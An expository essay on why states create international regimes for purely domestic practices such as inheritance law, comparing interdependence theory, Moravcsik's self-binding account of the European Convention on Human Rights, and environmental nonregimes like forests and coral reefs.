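# When international regimes form without cross-border effects, and whether norm advocacy can take their place

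## Regimes, interdependence and the problem of purely domestic practice

In the study of world politics, an international regime is the set of rules, norms and procedures that states agree on for one issue, such as whaling, air travel or the treatment of prisoners. Many regimes deal with problems that cross borders. If a factory in one country releases a gas that thins the ozone layer, people in every country receive more ultraviolet light, and no government can protect its people by acting alone. By contrast, a law that bars a woman from inheriting her father's land harms her, and perhaps her children, but not people in other countries. States have nevertheless negotiated treaties on both ozone depletion and, in the 1979 Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Women, how governments treat women at home.

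In the ozone negotiations, each government could limit its own factories in return for limits on everyone else's. Inheritance law offers no such exchange, since a government that keeps its existing law does its neighbours no measurable harm, and one that wants to repeal it can do so without a treaty. Joining a treaty also means giving up some sovereignty, because an outside body may then judge or constrain the government's domestic conduct. Moravcsik, in *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000), asks why any government, democratic or dictatorial, would favour an effective independent authority whose sole purpose is to constrain it at home.

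*The Social Construction of International Human Rights* (Donnelly, 2011) dates human rights as an established subject of international relations to the period after the Second World War, with a few earlier exceptions such as the efforts to end the slave trade. Before 1945, a government that massacred its own citizens committed no established international offence. Donnelly explains that during the Holocaust, Germany may have been liable for its treatment of people in the territories it occupied, but in killing German nationals it was exercising a sovereign right. Diplomats who reasoned from material national interest saw no such interest threatened by the killing. The Nuremberg trials, the United Nations Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 broke with that position, and treaties on racial discrimination, civil and political rights, and torture followed over the next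 four decades.

### What counts as a regime

*Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) gives the standard definition of a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures "around which actors' expectations converge" on a particular issue between states. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are standards of behaviour expressed as rights and obligations. Rules prescribe or forbid particular acts, and decision-making procedures are the prevailing ways of making and carrying out collective choices. In a regime on women's rights, the belief that women and men have equal worth would be a principle, and the duty of states to end discrimination would be a norm. A ban on inheritance laws that favour sons would be a rule, and a committee that reads states' reports would be part of the procedures.

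Krasner gives principles and norms more weight than rules and procedures. States can change the rules and procedures and keep the same regime, but if they change the principles or norms, they have a new regime or none. He also distinguishes regimes from temporary bargains, using an example from the political scientist Robert Jervis. In the Korean War, the belligerents observed certain restraints, such as not bombing each other's sanctuaries. Those restraints rested on short-term calculation and changed when interests and power did, so Jervis would not call them a regime.

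This definition does not require a treaty or even a written text, and critics have long called it vague. Researchers have tried three ways of deciding whether a regime exists, which Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996) compare in *Interests, Power, Knowledge*. Some look at behaviour and find a regime where states mostly follow the rules. Others look for shared understanding, which can survive many violations as long as governments excuse or condemn them as violations. Robert Keohane, a leading regime theorist, rejected both approaches. He argued that researchers who infer a regime from behaviour cannot then use the regime to explain that behaviour, and that nobody can establish how far governments' understandings are really shared. He preferred to look for explicit rules to which governments have agreed. This test is easy to apply, but governments may never put those rules into practice.

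*International Nonregimes* (Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues, 2007) defines a regime formally, as a binding treaty among several states, even if the treaty achieves nothing. Moravcsik's focus is narrower still, but he limits the scope of his study rather than redefining the word. He sets aside what he calls "purely rhetorical human rights documents" and examines only enforceable commitments, arguing that a right without a remedy is of little use. He still describes the United Nations human rights system as a regime, though a notably weak one.

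These choices can reverse the answer to whether regimes form without cross-border effects. By 1960, the Universal Declaration was twelve years old, but the United Nations General Assembly had adopted it as a declaration, without the legal force of a treaty. The UN Commission on Human Rights had resolved in 1947 that it had no power to act on complaints, and by 1954 states had largely abandoned work on a covenant that would turn the Declaration into law. On Krasner's definition, states had arguably still built a global regime on how governments treat their own people, and Donnelly does call it a regime, though one with little in it beyond a strong statement of norms. On the treaty definition, they had not, except on a few specific wrongs such as genocide, the subject of a 1948 convention. A researcher who looks only for enforceable commitments would find little at the global level but a good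 deal in Western Europe, where the European Convention on Human Rights, in force since 1953, provided for a commission to review petitions and a court whose judgments bind governments.

The treaty definition is the most practical of these for comparing cases, because anyone can check whether a treaty exists, and researchers can then measure how strongly it is enforced.

### Material and moral interdependence

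An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than whoever causes it. Many externalities stay within one country. If a tannery pollutes a river that never leaves the country, it harms the villages downstream, and the national government can deal with it. Externalities that cross a border create cross-border interdependence, in which what one state does or allows at home materially affects people in others.

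Moral interdependence is concern in one state about how people are treated in another, without material effects across the border. One way to distinguish it from material interdependence is to ask whether people abroad would still be affected if they knew nothing about the cause. Ozone loss burns people's skin whether or not they know what caused it, while a foreign inheritance law affects an outsider only if she learns of it and minds.

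Donnelly (1986), in *International human rights*, gave this second kind a large role. He attributed the growth of international action on human rights since 1945 largely to "expanding perceptions of moral interdependence and community", together with greater national commitment and the growing ideological appeal of human rights. Any such account risks circularity, because moral concern can't explain a treaty if the treaty is the only evidence of that concern. The claim needs separate evidence, preferably that somebody made a sacrifice to act on their concern. Some such evidence exists. In 1973, for instance, the United States Congress began to link foreign aid to the human rights performance of recipient governments.

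The distinction between material and moral effects is not always clear. Persecution drives refugees across borders, and some governments have held that oppression at home leads to war abroad. Moravcsik allows for this when he writes that human rights institutions are not designed "primarily" to regulate cross-border externalities. Inheritance law is still a good test because its effects are mostly domestic.

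The two kinds of interdependence also differ in who has a reason to enforce the rules. A state harmed by a neighbour's broken trade promise can raise its own tariffs in response, but no government would disinherit its own women in response to a neighbour's discriminatory inheritance law. Most human rights treaties formally let governments challenge one another, but Moravcsik reports that governments almost never do. Where enforcement works, it is mainly because the treaty lets individuals bring cases against their own government.

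### The treaties that do not exist

A nonregime is an issue on which one could expect a treaty but none exists. Dimitrov and colleagues sort nonregimes by how far states got. States never began to negotiate a treaty on coral reefs, while they negotiated for years on forests and stalled. On other issues, they tried and gave up. An issue can also move back and forth between these stages. The drafters of the Havana Charter, a trade agreement of the 1940s, tried to include international rules against business monopolies, but the effort collapsed when the US Congress rejected the charter. The European Union and the United States revived the effort in the 1990s, but it had not produced a treaty by the time Dimitrov and colleagues wrote.

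They collected such failures because most comparative research on how regimes form had looked only at treaties that came about, and so had no control group. A sample of successes cannot separate a cause from something that is present whether or not a treaty forms. For example, if networks of scientific experts were at work before all twenty environmental treaties in a study, but also on eighteen of twenty issues without a treaty, their presence would do little to explain why treaties form. These figures are invented, but regime theorists had credited expert networks with a critical role in environmental treaties, and such networks were just as active on coral reefs, where no treaty formed. The experts may still matter, because a factor that is necessary for a treaty but not sufficient will be present in every success and in some failures.

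States have no treaty on countless matters, so it is hard to choose which failures to study. Dimitrov and colleagues therefore include a nonregime in their comparison only if states could have gained mutually from a treaty and at least one other favourable condition was present, such as pressure from civil society groups or the backing of the dominant power. This criterion is meant to exclude matters on which states normally do not cooperate, such as street litter and noise.

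That rule is sensible for most purposes, but it suits domestic practices poorly. If "gain" means material gain, the rule excludes nearly all of them from the comparison. Cross-border interdependence will then look necessary for a regime to form because nearly all the remaining cases involve it. Litter and inheritance law both have almost no effect abroad, so cross-border interdependence cannot explain why states wrote a treaty that covers one and ignored the other.

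### Writing a treaty, joining it and obeying it

Success can also mean several things, which the stages of a treaty help to distinguish. Negotiators agree on a text and open it for signature. A government signs to show that it intends to join, but if the treaty requires ratification, signing alone does not bind the state to its terms. The state formally consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in parliament. Many treaties enter into force only once a fixed number of states have ratified them. The two UN human rights covenants, on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights, opened for signature in December 1966 but took nearly ten years to get the 35 ratifications each needed.

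A state may also join the treaty with a reservation, a statement that exempts it from part of the treaty. For example, a government might ratify a treaty against discrimination but enter a reservation to the article on inheritance. A count of ratifications would include that state, even though daughters there would inherit no more than before.

The creation of a treaty, states' decisions to join it, and changes in their conduct are separate outcomes, and a cause of one may have no bearing on the others. Moravcsik studied treaty creation, through the 1949–50 negotiations that produced the European Convention. He found that the main advocates of binding obligations were the governments of newly established democracies, while long-established democracies sided with dictatorships in opposing them. He explains this by self-binding, in which a government uses a treaty to limit what its successors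 can do, and argues that new democracies have the most to fear from the next government. Simmons, in *Why Commit?*, studied decisions to join, using global data on six core UN human rights treaties. She found little evidence of self-binding and the strongest evidence for what she calls external socialisation, roughly the influence of other states' expectations on a government. The two findings are compatible because they concern different outcomes and very different treaties, and Simmons still considers self-binding a persuasive account of how the European regime began.

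Conduct is the hardest of the three to establish. The European Convention has the best record. Moravcsik reports that in hundreds of cases governments amended laws, reopened trials or paid damages after a ruling or a settlement. The committees that supervised the UN covenants began with far less power. Donnelly points out that states had to send them periodic reports, but the committees could not find violations or seek remedies for victims. Even where members of a treaty behave well, the treaty may not be the reason, since governments that already respect a right can join with little change to what they do.

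Hasenclever and colleagues also distinguish members' obedience to the rules from the regime's success in achieving its purpose. A state can comply by repealing its inheritance law while families go on leaving land to their sons. Violations also do not show that a regime has ended. Governments bug embassies in secret, which Krasner takes as a sign that the norm protecting diplomats still holds. But he regards the seizure of American diplomats in Iran, by groups with the government's approval, as a challenge to the regime itself.

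Researchers have offered four main explanations of why states make treaties on practices that harm only their own people. The interdependence view is that regimes form where cross-border effects give states something to gain from joint rules, so a treaty on a purely domestic practice should either not exist or have no substance. The self-binding view is that governments accept outside constraint for domestic reasons, above all to bind later governments. A third view attributes these treaties to moral interdependence, which norm advocacy (the organised effort to have a practice seen as wrong and banned by states) can turn into pressure for a treaty. The most sceptical explanation is that governments sign because they risk little by making a promise that won't be enforced, and can take credit for it without changing anything at home.

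## The view that regimes need cross-border effects

The interdependence view starts from what a government could gain from a shared rule but not by acting alone. The best-known version of this reasoning is Robert Keohane's *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982), which treats governments much as economists treat firms. In this account, governments can refuse any deal on offer, and they join a regime when they expect to gain more than they give up. No world government can force an arrangement on them, so a regime resembles a contract more than a law. Keohane accepts that states bargain unequally. A powerful state can narrow a weak state's options before the talks begin, and the weak state then chooses the best of those that remain.

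### What states gain from a shared rule

*After Hegemony* (Keohane, 1984) distinguishes cooperation from harmony and discord. In harmony, each government's policy already helps the others reach their goals, even though it chose that policy without considering them, so they have nothing to negotiate. In discord, governments see each other's policies as obstacles and don't adjust their own. Cooperation happens when they do adjust, so it always begins from an actual or potential conflict. In Keohane's example, trade does not produce harmony even though consumers gain from cheap imports, because the industries that lose out ask for protection. A government that grants it shifts part of the cost onto exporters abroad, and governments then negotiate to limit the damage they do each other.

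By this reasoning, an inheritance law that favours sons gives neighbouring governments no policies to coordinate. This is the main argument against expecting international regimes to form around domestic practices.

Cross-border harm does not by itself explain why states need a regime, because they might settle each dispute as it comes up. The economist Ronald Coase showed that those who cause a harm and those who suffer it can bargain their way to an efficient outcome if the law makes clear who is liable, everyone has full information, and bargaining costs nothing. Keohane reasoned that if all these conditions held between states, governments could strike each deal separately and would not need a regime. In world politics none of them holds. A country downstream of a polluter usually has no court that can enforce a judgment, it does not know exactly what the polluter discharges, and negotiations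 are expensive. A regime can help by setting out who owes what and by collecting information about what members do. It also gives them a framework for negotiating, so that ten states do not need 45 bilateral deals.

Keohane also argues that a regime forms only if its essential members have enough interests in common for all of them to gain from the agreements it makes possible.

States may fail to build a regime even when they have a common interest in one. In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), Young asks why states succeed in building regimes for some cross-border problems and fail on others that look similar. He derives conditions for success from a model of how states bargain, which he calls institutional bargaining. Acid rain illustrates how the pattern of harm can matter. West Germany and some other European countries both produced a great deal of acid pollution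 and suffered badly from it. Young thought this made a regime easier to devise in Europe than in North America, where the damage ran mainly from the United States to Canada. A common limit constrains a state that is both polluter and victim, but it also reduces the damage that state suffers.

### An illustration with ten states

In an invented example, ten states can each fit filters to their factory chimneys. Each state that acts pays 5, gains 2 from cleaner air at home, and gives every other state 0.5 because less smoke drifts across the border. A state that acts alone loses 3. If all ten act, each gains 2 from its own filters and 0.5 from each of the other nine states, or 6.5 in all, for a net gain of 1.5. The table shows the result for one state in each situation, with and without the drifting smoke.

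| What the state does | What the other nine do | Result with spillover | Result without spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | Nothing | −3 | −3 |
| Acts | Act | +1.5 | −3 |
| Nothing | Act | +4.5 | 0 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

With spillover, no state will act alone, even though its action would bring the ten states a total of 6.5 at a cost of 5. All ten would be better off under a rule that bound them all, but each would do even better if it alone were exempt. If eight states act together, each has a net gain of 0.5, while the two that stay out get 4 each without acting. If only seven act, they break even. A state in this position has good reason to want a treaty that enters into force only once enough others have ratified it.

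Without spillover, acting leaves the state 3 worse off whatever the others do, so their promises give it no reason to act. If its gain at home were 6 instead of 2, it would come out 1 ahead and would act on its own. A treaty does not change what it should do in either case. This is the strongest form of the interdependence view, and it does not assume that governments are callous. Other countries' reforms do not offset what a government loses by reforming, and a government that would gain can reform without them.

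The table shows the gain as the government values it, which may be very different from the gain to its people. A fair inheritance law might benefit women enormously while the government gives their benefit little weight, perhaps because it relies on the support of men who inherit under the old law. The obstacle is then domestic politics, and a bargain among ten governments with similar supporters would not remove it.

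### Why members keep to the rule

Even under a common rule, each state is tempted to cheat. Keohane explains this with the Prisoners' Dilemma, in which a prosecutor separately questions two partners in crime. If both stay silent, each gets thirty days in prison, and if both confess, each gets a year. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner gets five years. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve a year instead of thirty days. The ten states are in the same position. Each gets 4.5 by staying out instead of 1.5 by acting if the others act, and 0 instead of minus 3 if they do not.

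The result can change if the players expect to meet again. A state that cheats gains at first, but the others can stop cooperating in response, and over a long enough period the mutual punishment outweighs the early gain. Suppose the choice comes up every year, and the other nine states stop filtering for good once one state stops. The state that stops first gets 4.5 in the first year and nothing afterwards. A state that keeps to the rule gets 1.5 a year, so it draws level at the end of the third year and is ahead in the fourth. Keohane adds that the players must value future rewards for this to work. With these figures, a state does better by keeping to the rule if it values a gain next year at more than two-thirds of the same gain this year.

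States can enforce the agreement through reciprocity, without an outside enforcer, by threatening to stop filtering if others cheat. The threat is believable because a state saves money by no longer filtering once the agreement has collapsed. Reciprocity does require that members can see who is cheating, which is one reason the information a regime collects is valuable. In a large group, however, a state that stops filtering in response to one cheat also hurts all the states that kept their word.

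Reciprocity fails for a domestic practice because states have no benefit to withdraw from each other. When one of the ten states stops filtering, every other state loses 0.5, but a state's neighbours would lose nothing if it brought back an unequal inheritance law.

Governments can still punish a violation through another issue. Keohane points out that agreements between states are usually part of larger arrangements. A deal on a single tariff belongs to the wider trade regime, which is tied to arrangements on money, energy, aid and military security. He also gives a version of the Prisoners' Dilemma in which both prisoners belong to the Mafia and stay silent because it would kill anyone who confessed. A group of trading states could likewise make access to its market depend on how a government treats its citizens. But cutting off trade is costly to the state that does it, and that state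 gets no material benefit from stopping an offence that does it no material harm. Linking the issues explains how states could enforce such a rule, but some of them would still need a reason to want it.

### Ozone and forests

Environmental negotiations offer a test of the argument, because some produced binding treaties and others, on equally well-known problems, did not. In a 2003 article, the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov compared ozone depletion with forest loss. He divided scientific knowledge about an environmental problem into its extent, its causes and its cross-border consequences, and argued that states need reliable knowledge of the cross-border consequences before they will make a treaty.

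The ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. These gases were then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. British scientists had reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but when governments signed the protocol, researchers were still arguing about its cause and had not yet established a clear decline over the rest of the world. They were surer that ozone loss would cause more skin cancer by letting in more ultraviolet light, and that CFCs released in one country mix into the atmosphere above every country.

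The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the lives the controls would save were worth far more than the cost of replacing the chemicals. That makes ozone an easier case than the ten-state illustration, because a country with so much to gain might cut its emissions even if nobody else did. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans on its own in 1978. It still had reason to want a treaty, since it could not protect its people from other countries' emissions by itself. The protocol also barred its members from buying the controlled chemicals from countries that stayed outside, which let them put pressure on those countries without releasing more CFCs themselves.

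Governments, by contrast, discussed forests for over a decade without agreeing on a binding treaty. Dimitrov and colleagues trace the talks from a proposal in the late 1980s for a global forest convention. Industrialised countries tried to start negotiations in the run-up to the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, but developing countries blocked them, seeing any forest treaty as a tool for interfering with their sovereignty. In 1995, governments set up an Intergovernmental Panel on Forests. It met four times and produced some 300 non-binding proposals for action, but its members could not agree on whether a convention was needed or on money for forest policy in poorer countries. A successor body met four times between 1997 and 2000. Brazil and the United States led the opposition to a treaty, joined by Australia, Japan and several developing countries. Canada, France, Norway and Russia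 supported one.

After these eight rounds, the delegates gave up on a binding agreement and set up the United Nations Forum on Forests, which both camps deliberately kept weak. Dimitrov attended its sessions as an observer. At the first, in New York in June 2001, he watched American delegates repeatedly propose deleting passages from the draft texts, including references to targets, timetables and responsibility for monitoring.

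Many of the factors usually used to explain a treaty's success were also present for forests. The public cared about forests, environmental groups lobbied governments continuously, and governments agreed that forests were disappearing at an unsustainable rate. In 2001, states concluded a treaty on persistent organic pollutants, which are long-lasting toxic chemicals that few people could have named. Dimitrov and colleagues find it odd that such an obscure problem got a treaty when forests did not.

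Scientific knowledge about forests was almost the reverse of that about ozone. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization regularly published detailed and reliable figures on how fast forests were disappearing. Scientists also knew the main causes, which were commercial logging, clearing for farms and pasture, and the building of roads and dams. But they could not say with any confidence how much the loss of forest in one country harmed people in another. Most of the known damage was local or national, such as the loss of forests that regulate water supplies and provide livelihoods for nearby communities. Brazil and other countries could therefore argue that forests were national resources rather than a global commons.

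The strongest evidence comes from Canada, which wanted the treaty. Its diplomats openly acknowledged that countries could deal with the problem effectively through their own forest policies. If so, a treaty would have added little, as in the right-hand column of the table.

### Coral reefs and Arctic haze

Forests are a difficult case to interpret because powerful industries had money at stake. According to Dimitrov and colleagues, however, no interest group opposed protecting coral reefs, and tourist businesses and pharmaceutical companies stood to benefit. The United States, Japan, France and Australia protected their own reefs and helped found the International Coral Reef Initiative, in which about eighty governments took part. Even so, formal treaty talks never began. The initiative remained an informal network for sharing information and encouraging local projects, and its members unanimously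 preferred to keep it that way.

Scientists knew something about how much reef was dying and why, although they acknowledged that their global reports relied heavily on anecdote. The reports did not cover the consequences of reef loss, and researchers doubted that the damage extended far beyond the countries with reefs. The reef case fits Dimitrov's argument better than the forest talks do, because loggers cannot be blamed for the outcome. Yet the members may have preferred an informal network for other reasons. They thought it would influence governments better than another international agency would, and it spared them from having to set up and fund an institution.

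Arctic haze is a layer of polluted air that drifts north from industrial regions and hangs over the polar sea and land. Scientists discovered or rediscovered it in 1971. *Science and International Environmental Nonregimes* examines why no regime followed and finds that the opportunity to form one had closed by 2000. It attributes this mainly to the lack of documented and compelling cross-border harm to people or ecosystems, and traces that lack to the peculiar nature of the Arctic atmosphere.

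The haze refines the interdependence view by showing that cross-border pollution alone does not bring states to negotiate. They must also believe that the pollution does serious harm when it arrives. Without that belief, the smoke in the ten-state illustration would still drift across borders, but states would put the benefit of stopping it close to 0 instead of 0.5.

### How much the comparisons prove

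Dimitrov has acknowledged that ozone and forests differ in more than the state of the science. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell substitutes. Forest policy, as Dimitrov and colleagues point out, affects agriculture, the timber trade and hydroelectric power. It would also put a far heavier burden on countries with a lot of forest than on those with little. Any of these differences could have prevented a treaty even if the science had been perfect. Hasenclever and colleagues sort theories of regimes by whether they emphasize interests, power or knowledge. The forest talks offer support for all three, since the costs were high, the United States was opposed and the science was incomplete, and comparing only two cases cannot separate these causes.

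A government's interests may also shape its view of the evidence, rather than the other way round. *The role of expertise in governance processes*, which draws lessons for forestry from ozone and climate policy, treats national interests and sovereignty as no less important than claims to knowledge about a common good. A government with valuable timber has a reason to call the evidence of cross-border harm weak and to let others do the research that might strengthen it. Brazil's position is consistent with both a sincere reading of uncertain science and a desire to defend its right to clear land.

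Events after the talks of the 1990s provide a further test. When people burn or clear a forest, much of the carbon stored in its trees enters the air and warms the climate in every country. Since the talks, scientists have become surer of how much carbon forests hold and release. If weak knowledge of cross-border harm had been the main obstacle, a treaty should have become easier to reach.

Governments have mostly responded with softer measures. In December 2007, the UN General Assembly adopted an instrument on forests with "non-legally binding" in its official title. The Paris Agreement of 2015, the main climate treaty, encourages its members to conserve forests as stores of carbon but does not oblige them to stop clearing. The Tropical Forest Forever Facility, an investment fund that Brazil launched in November 2025, is meant to pay tropical countries for keeping their forests standing,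 but countries can turn down the money without breaking any rule.

On its face, this record counts against the idea that only better knowledge was missing. A supporter of the interdependence view can answer that states responded to the cross-border part of the problem by dealing with forest carbon in the climate treaties, and left the local damage to national governments. That answer is plausible, but this division is easier to explain afterward than it would have been to predict.

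The payments fit the theory more closely. A forest country bears most of the cost of conservation while the climate benefit goes to everyone, so reciprocal limits offer it little. Coase would have those who benefit pay. In the ten-state illustration, nine states could together pay the tenth 3.5 to act. The tenth would then end up 0.5 ahead instead of 3 behind, and the nine would still keep 1 of their combined gain of 4.5. But each of the nine would prefer the others to pay, so the original problem would return among the donors.

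Cross-border effects are not sufficient for a regime. Dimitrov and colleagues describe several issues on which states had strong material reasons to agree but had not done so by 2007. Companies that merge across borders must satisfy the competition authorities of several countries, but the United States and the European Union had very different systems and neither wanted to give up its own. Data privacy was similar. In 1995, the European Union threatened to cut off data transfers to the United States, and in 2000 they reached a compromise called Safe Harbor, which many American companies then failed to follow. In 1991, the American and Soviet governments each announced cuts to their short-range nuclear weapons, but neither made its cuts legally binding or let the other verify them.

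These failures barely weaken Keohane's theory, because he claimed only that common interests make regimes possible. Stronger evidence against it would be a substantive regime among states that had no material effect on one another. The environmental cases cannot show whether such regimes form, because all of them concern problems that someone at least suspected of crossing borders, and Dimitrov and colleagues chose their cases partly for the gains that a treaty could bring. The cases suggest that visible harm from abroad makes an environmental treaty more likely. They don't rule out treaties made for other reasons, and human rights treaties are the obvious candidates.

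Keohane's own assumptions leave room for such treaties. He takes governments' desire for agreements as given, and accepts that domestic politics and ideology help shape it. He assumes that states are selfish as a simplification, to show that even selfish states would sometimes cooperate. Rational players need not be selfish. In one of his variants of the Prisoners' Dilemma, a player would feel so guilty about cheating that she cooperates even when she expects her partner to betray her.

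The ten-state illustration also works if the 0.5 stands for concern instead of clean air. If people in each country cared enough about women elsewhere for their government to value each foreign reform at 0.5, each government would gain 1.5 from all ten reforming, as with the chimneys, although nothing material crosses a border. On this reading, the claim that regimes need cross-border effects holds only if governments care about nothing but material harm. Reciprocity would still be weak, because the government most likely to break the rule is the one that cares least about women abroad, and it would lose little if other governments reversed their reforms.

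## The view that governments bind themselves for domestic reasons

In the ten-state illustration, a state whose reform affects nobody abroad gains nothing from its neighbours' promises. Its government may still want a treaty if it worries about who will govern next. Suppose a new government repeals a law that bars daughters from inheriting land, and fears that a later government will bring the law back. The new government could write the repeal into the constitution, but a successor may amend the constitution or pack the courts. If the country has joined a treaty with an international court, a disinherited daughter can take her case to judges whom the successor cannot dismiss.

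Moravcsik takes this idea of self-binding from research on domestic politics. Politicians in power know that their opponents may replace them, so they hand some decisions to courts, central banks and agencies that will outlast them. This means giving up some of their own freedom, since a court may also strike down laws they like. They usually give up more when the court is international. Moravcsik (1998) points out in *Explaining the Emergence of Human Rights Regimes* that such a body is likely to hold all member states to common principles and make little allowance for national exceptions and compromises.

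Most negotiators of the European Convention on Human Rights expected enforcement to come from inside each country. An international court has no police force to use against a would-be dictator, but they expected its rulings to serve as a warning to voters, judges and members of parliament. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, the convention's chief French advocate, asked whether Fascism would have triumphed in Italy if an international court had tried the Fascists' 1924 murder of Giacomo Matteotti, a socialist politician.

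### When joining is worth the cost

Moravcsik argues that a government will bind itself when the benefit of reducing political uncertainty exceeds the sovereignty cost. If the benefit is split into three parts, the condition for joining becomes:

*chance of an undemocratic successor × loss it would cause × share of that loss the treaty prevents > sovereignty cost*

He puts no numbers on these quantities, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose a government sees a 0.3 chance that an undemocratic one will replace it, values the resulting loss at 100, and expects the treaty to prevent a fifth of that loss. The benefit is 0.3 × 100 × 0.2 = 6. If the sovereignty cost is 4, the government should join. In a settled democracy where the chance is only 0.02, the benefit falls to 0.4 and the government should stay out, even if it values democracy just as much. With the other figures unchanged,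 joining is worthwhile only if the chance is above 0.2.

Greater danger doesn't always make a treaty more attractive. If the likely successor is an army that would ignore foreign judges, the treaty would prevent little. With a chance of 0.6 and a preventable share of 0.05, the benefit is 3, again below the cost. A dictator has even less reason to join, because the treaty would protect the country from governments like his own, and the court would object to the methods that keep him in power.

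### Who wanted a binding convention

Political scientists had usually explained human rights regimes in one of two other ways. Realists argued that powerful states impose their values on weaker ones. Others, whom Moravcsik calls ideational theorists, argued that committed democracies and campaigners persuade other governments of the moral case for human rights. Under both explanations, established democracies should lead the campaign for these regimes, whereas under the self-binding view, new democracies should.

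| | Power | Persuasion | Self-binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Democratic great powers | Governments and citizens' groups in the most established democracies | New democracies |
| Who holds back | Weaker states | Newer democracies and less democratic states | Dictatorships, and established democracies unless the commitment is optional or symbolic |
| How states reach agreement | Threats and rewards | Persuasion through international networks | Bargaining between governments whose interests converge |
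| What increases cooperation | More power in the hands of a few democracies | More appealing norms and stronger networks | More immediate threats to democracy |

Moravcsik tested these predictions on two proposals in the negotiations of 1949–50. Compulsory jurisdiction would require every member to accept the court's authority, and individual petition would require them all to let private people bring cases. He counted a government as a supporter of binding enforcement only if it wanted both. He then grouped the governments by how long their countries had been continuously democratic, not counting German occupation as a break.

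| | For binding enforcement | Against, or abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic since before 1920 | Belgium | Britain, Denmark, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden |
| Democratic only since some point between 1920 and 1950 | Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, West Germany | None |
| Not yet a stable democracy | None | Greece, Turkey |

Fourteen of the fifteen governments took the side that the self-binding view predicts. The exception, Belgium, had at first sided with the other established democracies. Several other explanations fit much less well. Colonial powers were split, with France and Belgium in favour and Britain and the Netherlands against. Countries that Germany had invaded were also split, as were supporters of European integration.

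Fifteen governments are a small sample, however, and the result depends partly on how Moravcsik classified them. He counts Ireland and Iceland as new democracies, but neither had recently emerged from a dictatorship that might return. The split is also clearer on the court than on individual petition. By the time governments discussed petition, they could see that it would probably be optional, so their real positions are harder to determine.

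### What the negotiators said in public and in private

In the Council of Europe's assembly, the most common argument for the convention was that it would protect democracy against the far right and far left. Hitler and Mussolini had first come to power by constitutional means, and the French Communist Party was winning more votes than any other party. An Italian delegate stressed the danger of totalitarian movements in countries where democracy was not yet firmly established. When critics asked why democracies needed such a treaty, the British Conservative Sir David Maxwell-Fyfe replied that it offered "a system of collective security against tyranny and oppression".

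Britain's confidential papers show how officials in a settled democracy saw the convention. The Foreign Office advised the Cabinet in a 1950 memorandum that the convention was consistent with British law in all but a few trivial cases. Officials still saw no benefit that would justify even a small loss of control. The Foreign Office's legal adviser, W. E. Beckett, wanted a well-drafted convention but was "dead against anything like an international court" that individuals could use. A ministerial brief warned of lawsuits by "Communists, crooks, and cranks of every type", whereas French politicians feared that Communists might win an election.

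Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin told his negotiators to veto compulsory individual petition even if no other country agreed with them. Once Britain had made both petition and the court's jurisdiction optional, the Cabinet unanimously accepted the case for signing. Moravcsik found no evidence that any government had used threats or rewards to win stronger commitments, and little evidence that moral argument had changed governments' positions.

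This evidence is stronger on why Britain resisted than on why others wanted to be bound. The confidential records are British, and for the new democracies Moravcsik relies mainly on what their representatives said in debates and negotiations. He warns that governments can profess idealism in public without meaning it, and the same caution applies to speeches about defending democracy.

Governments also had international motives. Teitgen wanted a stable German democracy partly for French security. Britain dropped its opposition to the convention as a whole mainly because it feared that a totalitarian government on the Continent could become a military threat. Moravcsik considers these security concerns secondary, because the governments that pushed hardest for binding rules were those with the most to fear at home.

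The historian Marco Duranti argues instead, in *The Strasbourg court is anti-democratic, just as its founders intended*, that British Conservatives, above all Winston Churchill and Maxwell-Fyfe, conceived of the court as a way to constrain parliamentary majorities in Britain as well as abroad. *Revolution or Restoration?* similarly describes the convention as a conservative reaction to the postwar social democratic consensus. Labour was in office at the time, so on this account the Conservatives were trying to bind their opponents rather than a government of their own.

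The legal website Lawfare's discussion of Duranti's work distinguishes the people who conceived the convention from the governments that signed it. This makes the two accounts easier to reconcile, because politicians may want a court while in opposition and resist it once in power. The Conservatives governed Britain from 1951 to 1964 without accepting individual petition, which a Labour government accepted in January 1966.

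### What governments did once they could choose

The optional clauses allowed each government to bind itself without waiting for the others. If the new democracies had wanted the convention mainly to bind themselves, they should have been the first to accept these clauses. Hansard (1985), the official record of the British Parliament, lists the dates on which countries accepted individual petition. Sweden, which had opposed a compulsory court, was first, in February 1952. By the end of 1958, four of the six new democracies had accepted petition, but so had four of the six established democracies that had not supported binding enforcement.

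Italy and France came last of these twelve, in 1973 and 1981, although both had wanted binding rules and had politicians who feared a Communist victory. The Council of Europe's *Declarations made pursuant to former Articles 25 and 46* shows that France did not accept the court's jurisdiction until 1974. Italy and France may have delayed because the optional clauses were a poor way to bind later governments, since a government could accept them for a limited period. Italy's last declaration, for example, ran for three years, and a later government could have let it lapse. But West Germany accepted both clauses in 1955, so this cannot fully explain the delay.

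Moravcsik acknowledges that self-binding cannot be the main reason the regime later grew, because governments bound themselves further as their democracies became more secure. He does find support for the self-binding view in a 1994 reform that made the court's jurisdiction and individual petition compulsory for new members. The first three countries to ratify it were Bulgaria, Slovakia and Slovenia, all recently under communist rule.

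### Tests beyond Europe

Moravcsik expected to find a similar pattern elsewhere. In the early 1950s, the United States and Britain joined the Soviet Union, China, South Africa and Iran in opposing enforceable commitments in the planned UN covenant on civil and political rights. Newer democracies in continental Europe, Latin America and Asia supported such commitments. He offered this as suggestive evidence that needed further research.

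Simmons tested the argument on states' decisions to join. For every year from 1976, when the covenant entered into force, she scored each country's commitment to it from 0 to 6. A signature was worth 1 point and ratification 2. Optional steps, such as allowing a UN committee to hear individual complaints, could add as many as four more. Her first model used 2,510 observations, each covering one country in one year.

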